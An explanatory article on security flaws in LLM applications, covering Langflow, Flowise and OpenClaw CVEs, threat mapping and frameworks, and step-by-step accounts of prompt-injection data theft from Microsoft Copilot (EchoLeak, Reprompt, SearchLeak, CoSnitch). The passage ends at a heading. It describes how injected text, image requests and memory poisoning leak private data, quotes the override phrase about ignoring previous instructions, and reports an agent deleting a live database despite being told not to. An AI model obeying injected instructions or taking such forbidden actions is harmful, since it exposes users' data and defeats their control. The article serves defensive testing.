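# Security vulnerabilities in LLM applications and plugins: finding, reporting and fixing them

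## What an LLM application is made of and how flaws in it are recorded

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and displays or acts on what the model returns. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers questions about a worker's mail and files. Other examples are workflow builders such as Flowise and Langflow, which let users connect models, data and tools into their own applications, usually on a server they run themselves.

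Researchers keep finding a few kinds of security flaw in LLM applications and plugins. Some come from the way language models handle text. Others are old programming mistakes, which a developer can usually fix completely. A complete fix is harder to promise for the first kind. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of an application's parts.

### The parts, and one request through them

The model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself it cannot open a mailbox or send a message. It works only from what it learned in training and the prompt, which is the text that the application assembles and sends to it. The user's question is often a small part of the prompt, which usually also includes the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and passages from documents.

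The application adds those passages by retrieval, which means it searches a store of documents for material relevant to the question and copies what it finds into the prompt. Microsoft calls connecting an answer to real information in this way "grounding", and lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and the user's own attachments among the sources Copilot can draw on.

Many applications also let the model trigger actions. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search a calendar or send an email, and ordinary code in the application carries it out. The model itself only produces text, so a developer can put a check in the code that acts on it. An agent is an application that does this in a loop until the task is finished, feeding each result back to the model and letting the model's output determine the next step. Plugins add tools or data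 sources to an existing application, and connectors link it to an outside service such as a file store, though vendors use both words loosely. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way to make such connections.

Suppose a worker using a Microsoft 365 app asks Copilot what a supplier promised about a delivery date. According to Microsoft's architecture guide, Copilot first looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the organization's mail, files and other content. If it finds four emails from the supplier, it adds text from them to the question and sends the whole prompt to the model. Microsoft says that after the model responds, Copilot may query Graph again. It also runs security, compliance and privacy checks and generates any commands the response calls for. The answer then appears in the app, where the worker can review it.

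Copilot opens only data that the user already has permission to see, which keeps an intern's question from turning up the chief executive's mail. But the intern also has permission to read mail from strangers, so anyone who knows the intern's address can place text where Copilot may later retrieve it.

### Why retrieved text can take over

The model receives the question, the developer's instructions and the four emails as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put headings or tags around the emails to mark them as data, but these are more text in the same sequence, and they don't guarantee that the model will treat the emails that way.

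Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and solved it. In this attack, someone types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs them. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the value to the database separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and "there is only ever 'next token'".

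Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022, and at first the usual attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user supplies the instructions through an email, file, web page or tool result that the application retrieves. David C's example is a recruiter's system that scores résumés. A candidate hides a line in the résumé telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may well comply, although the candidate never had access to the system.

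Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications they built. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page a user was viewing, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them. They also classified the ways to deliver such instructions. An attacker can leave them on a public page for a search to retrieve, email them to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting them. A short first instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

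The paper describes two possible attacks on mail assistants. An assistant that can both read and send mail might follow instructions in a hostile message, gather personal data and email it out. It might also forward the hostile message to other people's assistants, spreading it like a computer worm. Both outcomes were hypothetical in 2023, though the paper's demonstrations show that attacks of this general kind can work. They don't measure how often such attacks succeed. In 2025, researchers disclosed a data-theft flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Known as EchoLeak, it let an attacker's email extract private data without a click from the victim.

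There is some disagreement about what prompt injection resembles. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. David C would rather drop the code comparison, because it encourages people to look for a complete fix, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can fix the classical version, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage, for instance by training models to prioritize instructions over retrieved data or by restricting what the application can do.

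The code comparison conveys how bad a successful attack can be, and the deputy comparison gives a more realistic idea of what a repair can achieve. David C's pessimism rests on how current models work and does not prove that no defense will ever succeed. It still supports a practical rule for judging an application today, which is to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. An attacker could make an assistant that only summarizes documents produce a false summary, and could make one that reads and sends mail leak the contents of the mailbox.

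### Misled models and ordinary bugs

In a prompt injection, the software may do exactly what its developers wrote, and the problem is the text that the model returns. Many flaws in LLM applications don't involve a misled model. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes one in Langflow. Versions before 1.3.0 had a web address for checking code that accepted requests from anyone on the network, without a login. By sending a crafted request, an attacker could run code of their choice on the server, which is called remote code execution. VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the description, classifies the flaw as missing authentication, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classifies it as code injection. Both labels fit, because the server evaluated code unsafely and did so without requiring a login.

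Path traversal is another old mistake. A program is supposed to serve files from one folder, but it accepts a file name that leads to other parts of the disk. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) traces one such bug to the part of Langflow that delivers users' profile pictures. Finding and fixing this bug requires no knowledge of language models. It let an attacker read any file that Langflow could open without logging in, including the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Upgrading prevents further reads but leaves a stolen key valid, so CrowdSec advises operators to upgrade and then replace the key.

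The worst cases often combine the two. Flowise's CSV Agent answers questions about tables of data by having a model write Python code and then running that code. According to BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026), an attacker could feed text into a workflow that used this component and steer the model into writing malicious Python. Flowise checked the code against a list of forbidden constructs, but code could get past the list, and it then ran without a proper sandbox (a restricted environment that keeps code away from the host machine). This let the attacker run code on the Flowise server without logging in. BugsToday is a secondhand source, but the severity score it quotes, 9.8 out of 10, comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to vendors.

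That attack required the model to write hostile code and the application to run it where it could do harm. If David C is right, no developer can guarantee that the model will never write such code. But developers can make sure that any code it writes runs where it can't do harm.

A single product can have all of these at once. *Langflow* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, describes four flaws in Langflow that IBM, its maker, disclosed in a security bulletin on October 28, 2026. One allowed attackers to get around the login, and another let them run code on the server, in both cases without an account. The third let a user with a low-privilege account get Langflow's built-in assistant to generate and submit a component containing operating-system commands. The fourth was weak protection of stored credentials. The first two scored 9.8, and the assistant flaw scored 8.8 because an attacker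 needed an account to exploit it.

### Hosted and self-hosted products

How a fix reaches users depends on who runs the software. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft repairs it there and customers have nothing to install. A server-side fix can reach millions of people at once. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had over 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, and that NHS England alone was rolling the product out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), the company gave no newer count of users when it next reported, in October, but said that daily use had grown by nearly half in a quarter. A flaw in Copilot reaches the same people until Microsoft fixes it, and customers can do little to speed that up.

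Langflow and Flowise are usually self-hosted, so each operator has to hear about a new version and install it. To fix the four flaws in IBM's October bulletin, operators running any version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 had to upgrade to 1.13.0, and IBM offered no workaround. Some products are available both self-hosted and as a cloud service run by the vendor. When attackers exploited a flaw in one of these, Metabase, a data-analysis tool outside the AI field, cloud customers received the patch automatically, while operators of their own copies had to act themselves, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

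Slow upgrades leave old flaws open to attack. Langflow's developers fixed the path traversal flaw in version 1.7.1 and strengthened the same code again in version 1.9.0, released on April 14, 2026. More than four months later, between August 19 and August 31, CrowdSec observed 275 IP addresses sending requests that matched the attack. This count does not measure how many Langflow servers were still vulnerable or how many the attackers got into, but it suggests that somebody thought old versions were still worth looking for.

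### How the industry records a flaw

A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-33497, is the public name of one known vulnerability, which lets vendors, researchers and customers be sure they mean the same bug. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers, each for an agreed range of products. A CNA may be a software vendor, an open source project, a coordination center, a bug bounty company or a research group, according to the CVE Program's *Become a CNA to Assign Your Own CVE IDs* (2019). Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found outside experts skeptical, partly because the plan did not address problems with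 software identifiers.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a formula that turns a description of a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. Its inputs include whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires a login or an action by the victim, and how much damage it does. Scores can vary with the scorer and the version of the formula. GitHub, acting as the CNA, gave Langflow's path traversal flaw 8.7 under version 4.0, while the NVD gave it 7.5 under version 3.1.

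The score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have exploited and sets deadlines for US federal agencies to deal with them. CISA added Langflow's code-checking flaw on May 5, 2025 and gave agencies until May 26. The catalog can lag behind attacks, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a flaw is safe to leave. The August 27, 2026 version listed six other Langflow flaws but not the path traversal one, eight days after CrowdSec had first seen attempts to exploit it. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 CISA also told federal agencies to set their patching priorities by real-world risk instead of CVSS scores.

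Most of these records begin with coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it only after a fix is ready or an agreed deadline has passed. The delay gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before attackers can read about it. Operators of a self-hosted product must then install the fix themselves, and the delay does not cover the time they take to do so. The public advisory for Langflow's path traversal flaw included a working demonstration, and on July 13, 2026 the maintainers of a widely used scanning tool added a test for the flaw. CrowdSec saw its first exploitation attempt five weeks later, but its detection rule had been running only since August 3, so it may have missed earlier attempts.

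## Mapping what an application reads, what it can reach and where data can leave

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to get text into the model's input, something worth taking and a way to get it out. A tester can list all three before sending any test messages. The lists show which attacks are possible in principle and how many combinations there are to try.

### Drawing up the lists

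The tester's first list covers text that an outsider can influence. Incoming email, shared files and web pages are obvious entries, but there are usually more. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes an open source agent that takes requests through messaging apps and can run commands on its user's computer. Its model also reads conversation history, tool results and the instruction files of add-ons called skills. For each entry, the tester asks who could have originally written the text. A note that an assistant saved last week belongs on the list if it summarizes a stranger's email.

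The second list covers the data the application can read and the actions it can take, such as sending mail, paying refunds or running code. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. Each entry should therefore record everything the credential permits, because an assistant that only looks up delivery dates may hold a key that can also delete orders.

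The third list covers exfiltration channels, the routes by which data can leave for an attacker. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways a tool could send data out "almost limitless". Any web request can carry stolen text in its address, including a request to load an image. A link can do the same once somebody clicks it. Filtered channels stay on the list because filters have gaps. Willison (2025) explained at the time of the EchoLeak attack on Copilot that the filters had missed a less common way of writing links and images.

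A fourth list, unrelated to the model, records every network address where the application accepts requests and whether each one requires a login.

Tool descriptions are a poor source for working out what a tool reads, what it can reach and where it sends data. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also reads a credentials file and sends the contents out with its request. The model sees only the description, which doesn't mention the credentials. Earlier research cited in the paper found that descriptions and code disagreed in 10% to 13% of cases.

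Two tools that look harmless can also leak data when used together. In another of their examples, one tool fetches the news and keeps its access key in memory that all the tools share. A second tool saves the user's preferences by copying that shared memory, including the key, to an outside server. Someone who checked each tool separately would probably approve both.

ACaM looks for such flows in an agent's source code. It relies on conventional program analysis and uses a language model only for judgments the analysis can't make, such as whether a condition in the code is a permission check. In 43 agents from public repositories, it found 123 paths that led to code execution or exposed credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path existed. They built working exploits for ten of the more serious findings. Attackers can't always use a path that exists in the code, so the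 ten exploits are stronger evidence of exploitable vulnerabilities than the 123 paths.

Some of what belongs on the map is outside the tools' code. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) presents a scanner that also checks for credentials left in deployment files and for MCP settings that grant too much access. The scanner found 40 of the 42 known flaws in a small benchmark, with six false alarms.

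Both programs need the source code. Someone judging a hosted product such as Copilot has to work from the documentation, the administrator's settings and a test account whose network traffic they can watch. If these don't answer a question, the right entry is "unknown". ACaM also marks code it can't resolve as unknown rather than safe.

### A support-desk assistant

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances gives its support staff an assistant. The assistant reads customers' tickets, the files attached to them and posts in the company's public forum, so it has three untrusted inputs. It can look up any customer's record and issue small refunds. Data can leave through four channels: the emails it sends to answer routine tickets, its answers in the forum, and the images and links that can appear in the summaries it shows staff.

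| Channel | How data could leave | What removing it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email replies | The assistant includes another customer's details in its answer to an attacker's ticket | Staff must send every reply themselves |
| Forum posts | The assistant publishes private details where anyone can read them | Staff must answer forum questions themselves |
| Images on the staff screen | The browser requests an image from the attacker's server, with private details in the address | Staff lose the product photos and diagrams in summaries |
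| Links on the staff screen | A staff member clicks a link with private details in the address | Staff must find order pages and help articles themselves |

Each input can pair with each channel, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 paths to test. In one, a hostile attachment makes the assistant put a customer's address into an image request. If the company removes images and forum posts, 3 × 2 = 6 paths remain, but staff have to open product diagrams separately and write the forum answers. That extra work may be acceptable if the forum is quiet but too much if it gets hundreds of questions a day.

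The company could keep the diagrams by allowing images only from its own server. That would be easier for staff, but the three image paths would stay on the test list so that someone checks that the restriction works.

Email replies are harder to give up because the assistant's job is to answer tickets. Allowing it to write only to the customer who opened the ticket is not enough, since an attacker can open one. Letting it look up only that customer's record would help more, but it could then no longer check whether other buyers had reported the same fault. This limit also depends on knowing who the customer is. In OpenClaw, Suwansathit and colleagues traced a recurring flaw to permission checks that relied on sender details that could change on the messaging platform.

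The twelve paths cover only data theft. The refund tool adds three more, one for each input, in which an attacker gets money without any data leaving. New features also change the count. If the assistant began saving ticket summaries and rereading them later, the summaries would be a fourth untrusted input, and the twelve data-theft paths would become sixteen. Each path needs more than one attempt, because a model may ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time.

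### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A quicker check that uses the same three lists is to look for Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The support-desk assistant has all three, and Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into handing over the data.

The check takes a few minutes and doesn't require source code. It is most useful to people who connect tools from different makers, because each tool may be acceptable alone and no single vendor sees the combination. Sometimes a single tool is risky by itself. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where an attacker would see them.

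The trifecta also suggests where to block an attack. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. He is suspicious of products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

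But the trifecta describes how an attacker could steal data, so it covers neither the refunds nor harm that happens without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related failures and vulnerabilities, 92 of which involved no adversary. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes. The registry can't show how common such accidents are, because it contains only what people chose to publish. The accidents are still a reason to list what an application can do, even where no outsider can influence its input.

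Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers the refunds. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions or another reliable check.

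In Meta's main example, a spam message instructs an email assistant to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can stop this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or having a person check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. The support desk has fewer options because its customers are strangers and it can't help them without their records, so only the third property can be restricted. Under the rule, a person would approve refunds and replies, and the company would lose much of the automation it wanted.

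Meta allows some flexibility within a session. An agent could search the web first and then switch permanently to internal data, with outside communication turned off. A travel assistant could keep its access to the web and the user's details if a person confirmed each booking and the assistant visited only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it had constructed itself. This last condition prevents the assistant from leaking data by including it in an address.

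In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe". He pointed out that this combination can do harm even without access to private data. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files is one example. Meta accepted the point and revised the diagram. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege (giving software only the access it needs), and warns that a user may approve a request without reading it.

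The rule is better for design reviews because it accounts for harmful actions, while the trifecta is easier to remember and explains data theft more directly. Neither replaces the list of paths, because the support desk meets all three conditions under both, whether it has twelve paths or six. Designs that enforce separation inside the application can make the remaining paths safer, but they are part of the repair.

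Neither check detects a missing login requirement like the one in Langflow's code-checking flaw. A Langflow server with that flaw would have passed both checks if it had no private data and no untrusted documents, but attackers could still have taken it over.

### Where the recorded flaws lie

Most publicly recorded vulnerabilities are ordinary flaws of this kind. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, gathered 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open source projects from public databases, a bug bounty platform and security companies' reports. They classified them by hand and counted 81.5% as traditional flaws. Path traversal accounted for 22.9% of the total, injection for 17.2% and faulty access control for 14.4%.

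The other 18.5% were specific to LLM systems, but most of these did not involve a misled model either. The largest group, 10.2% of the total, came from unsafe handling of resources such as model files, some of which can run code when a program loads them. Only 24 vulnerabilities, or 4.5%, came from prompt injection that led to unsafe use of the model's output.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open source components and asked whether the attack had to pass through a language model. It did in 41 cases, or 1.4%. That percentage depends heavily on the sample, since the reviewers judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities to be unrelated to LLMs. The 41 cases are about a third of the remaining 116.

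In 20 of the 41 cases, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven involved database queries written by the model, seven involved the model's choice of tools or of the inputs to them, and seven came from displaying or parsing the model's output unsafely. About half of the 41 were rated critical in severity. A tester with little time should probably look first for any place where the application executes what the model writes.

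Newer disclosures follow the same pattern. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for LLM-related terms and found 295 advisories. The most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of untrusted data, and they found no new kind of coding mistake. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) narrowed 119 CVE records to 24 genuine MCP flaws, mostly command injection, path traversal and remote code execution.

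Agents have more places for such mistakes. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories about OpenClaw, filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026, by the part of the system at fault:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Intake of messages from chat platforms | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
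| Interface that carries out tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container that isolates tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

Three of the gateway and command-execution flaws, none rated above high severity, together formed a complete route from a tool call to running code on the host machine, which a list of separate bugs would not have shown.

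The OpenClaw figures come from one project, and each category's share of the advisories changed quickly. The rules on commands were the largest category in February, with 24.2% of the 190 advisories filed by then, but had fallen to third by April. This could easily reflect where researchers were looking. The broader studies have a similar weakness. A single bug bounty platform supplied 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied, so its choice of projects and rewards influenced the results. Academic attention is uneven too. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers and found a fourteen-fold gap in coverage between what agents take in and the actions they carry out.

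These counts also come mainly from open source software, where outsiders can read the code and maintainers publish advisories, so they are weak evidence about hosted assistants such as Copilot. A flaw's share of the advisories does not measure how much of the danger it accounts for. Prompt injection is rare in the record partly because a CVE describes a defect in a particular product, while language models in general tend to follow instructions in retrieved text.

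The studies justify spending much of a test on logins, file paths and command handling, especially in a self-hosted product. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly reachable LLM services and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable vulnerability.

### What the OWASP and MITRE categories are good for

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes two top-ten lists of risks. The 2025 list for LLM applications includes prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain risks, improper output handling and excessive agency (giving a model more autonomy or permission than is safe). The list for agentic applications, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), includes agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution, and memory and context poisoning.

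The lists are useful for checking a finished map. A tester whose map has nothing under memory poisoning, for example, can check whether the application really saves no text between sessions. The lists also give testers, vendors and customers a common vocabulary. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of threats to AI systems, is more useful for describing the techniques an attacker used, step by step.

The two lists are much less useful for counting vulnerabilities, because their categories overlap. If a hostile attachment makes the support-desk assistant leak an address through an image, that is prompt injection, improper output handling and sensitive information disclosure on the LLM list, and agent goal hijack on the agentic list. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, applied the agentic list to 451 records and gave 350 of them more than one category. When Shifat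 and colleagues labeled 100 advisories with the LLM list, 37 received more than one label. Of the 18 that involved prompt injection, ten also involved excessive agency.

The most common label in that sample was supply chain, with 44 advisories, but it covered very different mistakes. Six of the 44 were for services with no login check, a flaw that has no category of its own on the LLM list. A developer who read only "supply chain" might look for a compromised package when the problem was the missing login check.

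## Testing assistants that read private data, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot has two parts of the lethal trifecta in ordinary use, because it reads private data and strangers can email its users. The third part is a way to send data out, and it is the only one a vendor can realistically control, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's write-up of a conference talk. Much of the work in testing such an assistant is finding ways to send data out.

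Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published a series of attacks on Microsoft's assistants. Some affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, and others affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The researchers demonstrated the attacks themselves, and nobody has reported that criminals used them. Criminal use could still have gone unreported. Microsoft can search its own servers for signs of an attack, but customers would often have noticed little because the traffic looked like Copilot's normal activity.

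### EchoLeak, from the email to the image request

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and published it on June 11, after Microsoft had fixed Copilot on its servers. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own write-up. The attacker has no account in the victim's organization and cannot ask Copilot anything, but can send an email. The attack is zero-click because the victim never has to open the email and only needs to use Copilot normally, by asking it a question at some point.

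The email reaches the model only if Copilot retrieves it for a question, and an email about a single subject would rarely match. Many search systems convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Aim Labs guessed that Copilot worked similarly and would split a long message into separately searchable pieces. The team sent one long email with sections on several office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is hard to judge how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

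Microsoft runs incoming text through a classifier, a program trained to recognize prompt injection. The classifier missed the email because the instructions in it read like a request to the employee and did not mention AI. Any such filter will have trouble with this, since a lot of office mail asks people to do things. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic attacks to train classifiers on.

Once in the prompt, the attacker's email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. That information could include earlier turns of the chat, anything Copilot had retrieved from the organization's mail and files, and details such as the user's name. The employee's question therefore affected what the attacker could get. For example, a question about salaries could have brought salary data into the same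 prompt as the attacker's email.

An address in an answer leaks data only when something requests it, so Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers. But it wrote those answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that has several ways to write a link, and Copilot's filter missed a less common one. This gave Aim Labs a working leak, but the employee still had to click a strange link.

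Images removed the need for a click, because a browser requests any image in an answer as soon as it displays the answer. Copilot's filter had the same gap for images as for links. The browser also enforced a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. The list included Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server, so Aim Labs searched those services for one that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint that worked only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and one in Teams that had no such condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and the attacker could read the stolen data in the address of that second request.

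The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, the later academic case study, that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. They add that the classifier would have caught a crude injection, such as an email telling Copilot to ignore its previous instructions. A tester who tried only crude wording would therefore not have found the gaps behind the classifier.

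Ravia thinks "prompt injection" is too broad a label to build defenses around and proposes a narrower one, "LLM scope violation". It covers cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Aim Labs had developed a commercial guardrail against such violations, so it had an interest in the new name. The idea is still useful to a defender, because an email from outside the company has little reason to refer to the contents of other people's documents, even if its tone is innocent.

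Sources disagree somewhat about how new EchoLeak was. Researchers had been demonstrating leaks through images since 2023, beginning with Bing Chat, and Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of those attacks. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they write that attacks like EchoLeak were largely considered theoretical before it. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier demonstrations needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or tightly limited what could leak, whereas EchoLeak worked on someone who was simply asking about their work.

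### Reprompt and the HTML preview

The Reprompt attack, which Microsoft had patched by January 2026, used a link rather than an email in the victim's inbox. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis used it against Copilot Personal. A link to Copilot can contain a question, written by an attacker, that is already entered when the page opens. Anyone who clicks the link goes to a genuine Microsoft site, where Copilot treats the attacker's words as the user's own and acts on them with the user's access.

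This entry point bypasses any defense that relies on treating retrieved text as untrusted, because the attacker's text arrives where the user's input should be. Following the usual advice to check where a link leads doesn't stop it either.

Copilot sent the data out in the addresses of web pages it fetched. It checked these addresses and removed sensitive text, but only on the first request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but included it when the request was repeated. Taler suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast. The researchers could obtain the user's name and location and a summary of the last conversation.

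The page that Copilot fetched could also contain new instructions. An attacker's server could receive one answer and send back a new request based on it. Inspecting the original link would not reveal what the attacker had taken, and closing the tab did not stop the exchange.

Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had a different flaw at the time. In the autumn of 2025, the researcher behind Embrace The Red noticed that Copilot could now display web pages in a preview inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images but still loaded fonts from outside servers, which could also be used to leak data. In one demonstration, a user with a malicious shared Word document open typed a short greeting to Copilot, which then searched the mailbox for a particular email and leaked its contents.

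Users normally had to switch to the preview by hand, which should have limited the danger, but instructions in the document could reliably make Copilot show it. Microsoft finished fixing this flaw, CVE-2026-24299, in March 2026.

The same research found that the content security policy differed between Word, Excel, SharePoint and the other products Copilot runs inside, so a channel that was closed in one could be open in another. Copilot had also gained a long-term memory, and a document could plant an instruction there that made Copilot leak passwords the user pasted into later conversations. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to this memory did not appear in the audit log.

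### SearchLeak and the image that loaded too early

Varonis researchers also tried the link technique on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot and were surprised that it worked. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the resulting attack, CVE-2026-42824, which Varonis made public in June.

The search page takes its query from the link, and Copilot treated that query as instructions to follow as well as words to search for. An attacker could therefore write a link that made Copilot find a recent email and put its title into the address of an image. The victim only had to click the link once.

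As a safeguard against images in its answers, Copilot wrapped each answer so that the browser would show any HTML, the code that web pages consist of, as plain text. But it added the wrapping only when the answer was complete, while the browser displayed each piece of the answer as the model generated it. The browser therefore requested the image before the wrapping turned it into harmless text. This is called a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Someone who looked only at the finished answer would have thought that the safeguard had worked.

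The content security policy still blocked images from the attacker's server, but it allowed them from Bing. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches the picture to analyze it. The browser sent Bing an address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen title, and Bing requested it. The policy could not prevent this because it governs only the browser's requests.

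Even a stolen email title can be harmful, because titles often contain login codes. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these codes are often valid for several minutes. The attack could also reach the rest of the user's mail, meeting details and any SharePoint or OneDrive files that Copilot had indexed.

Taler stresses that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Without the link, the attacker could not put an image into the answer. Without the early display, the image would have become plain text, and without Bing, the browser would have blocked the request. Only the link weakness was specific to AI. Race conditions and servers that fetch any address they receive are old web flaws with well-understood fixes, so a developer could have stopped this attack without making the model better at resisting instructions.

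### CoSnitch and connected accounts

CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), from August 2026, was another attack on Copilot Personal through a link. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an undocumented setting that an attacker could add to the link to make Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Varonis' accounts of its two attacks on Copilot Personal differ on whether this setting was necessary. Taler describes the link in Reprompt as running the prompt immediately, but *CoSnitch* says it only filled in the text box until the user pressed Enter. Microsoft may have changed the behavior in between. A tester should open such a link to check whether the prompt runs without the user pressing Enter.

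The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot. They asked why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and kept asking about the reasons it gave. While explaining that this was impossible, Copilot named the setting and described the protections that supposedly disabled it. The researchers then built a link with the setting, and it worked. Language models also make up plausible details about themselves, so such an answer is unconfirmed until someone tests it.

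Copilot Personal can connect to Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. Copilot treated any request to a connected account as coming from the user, so an attacker's prompt could search them all. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. As in Reprompt, the data was sent out when Copilot fetched a web page. An employer that had never bought Copilot could still have been exposed if its staff had connected work accounts to Copilot Personal.

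Another flaw let hidden text on a web page add an instruction to Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The user still received a normal-looking summary. Varonis describes the change as permanent, though a user who checked the memory settings could delete it. Changing a password or signing out of every device did not remove it. In one demonstration, the planted instruction made Copilot describe a known vulnerability as no risk, so the attack could do harm without leaking any data.

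### ReLeak's three ways out

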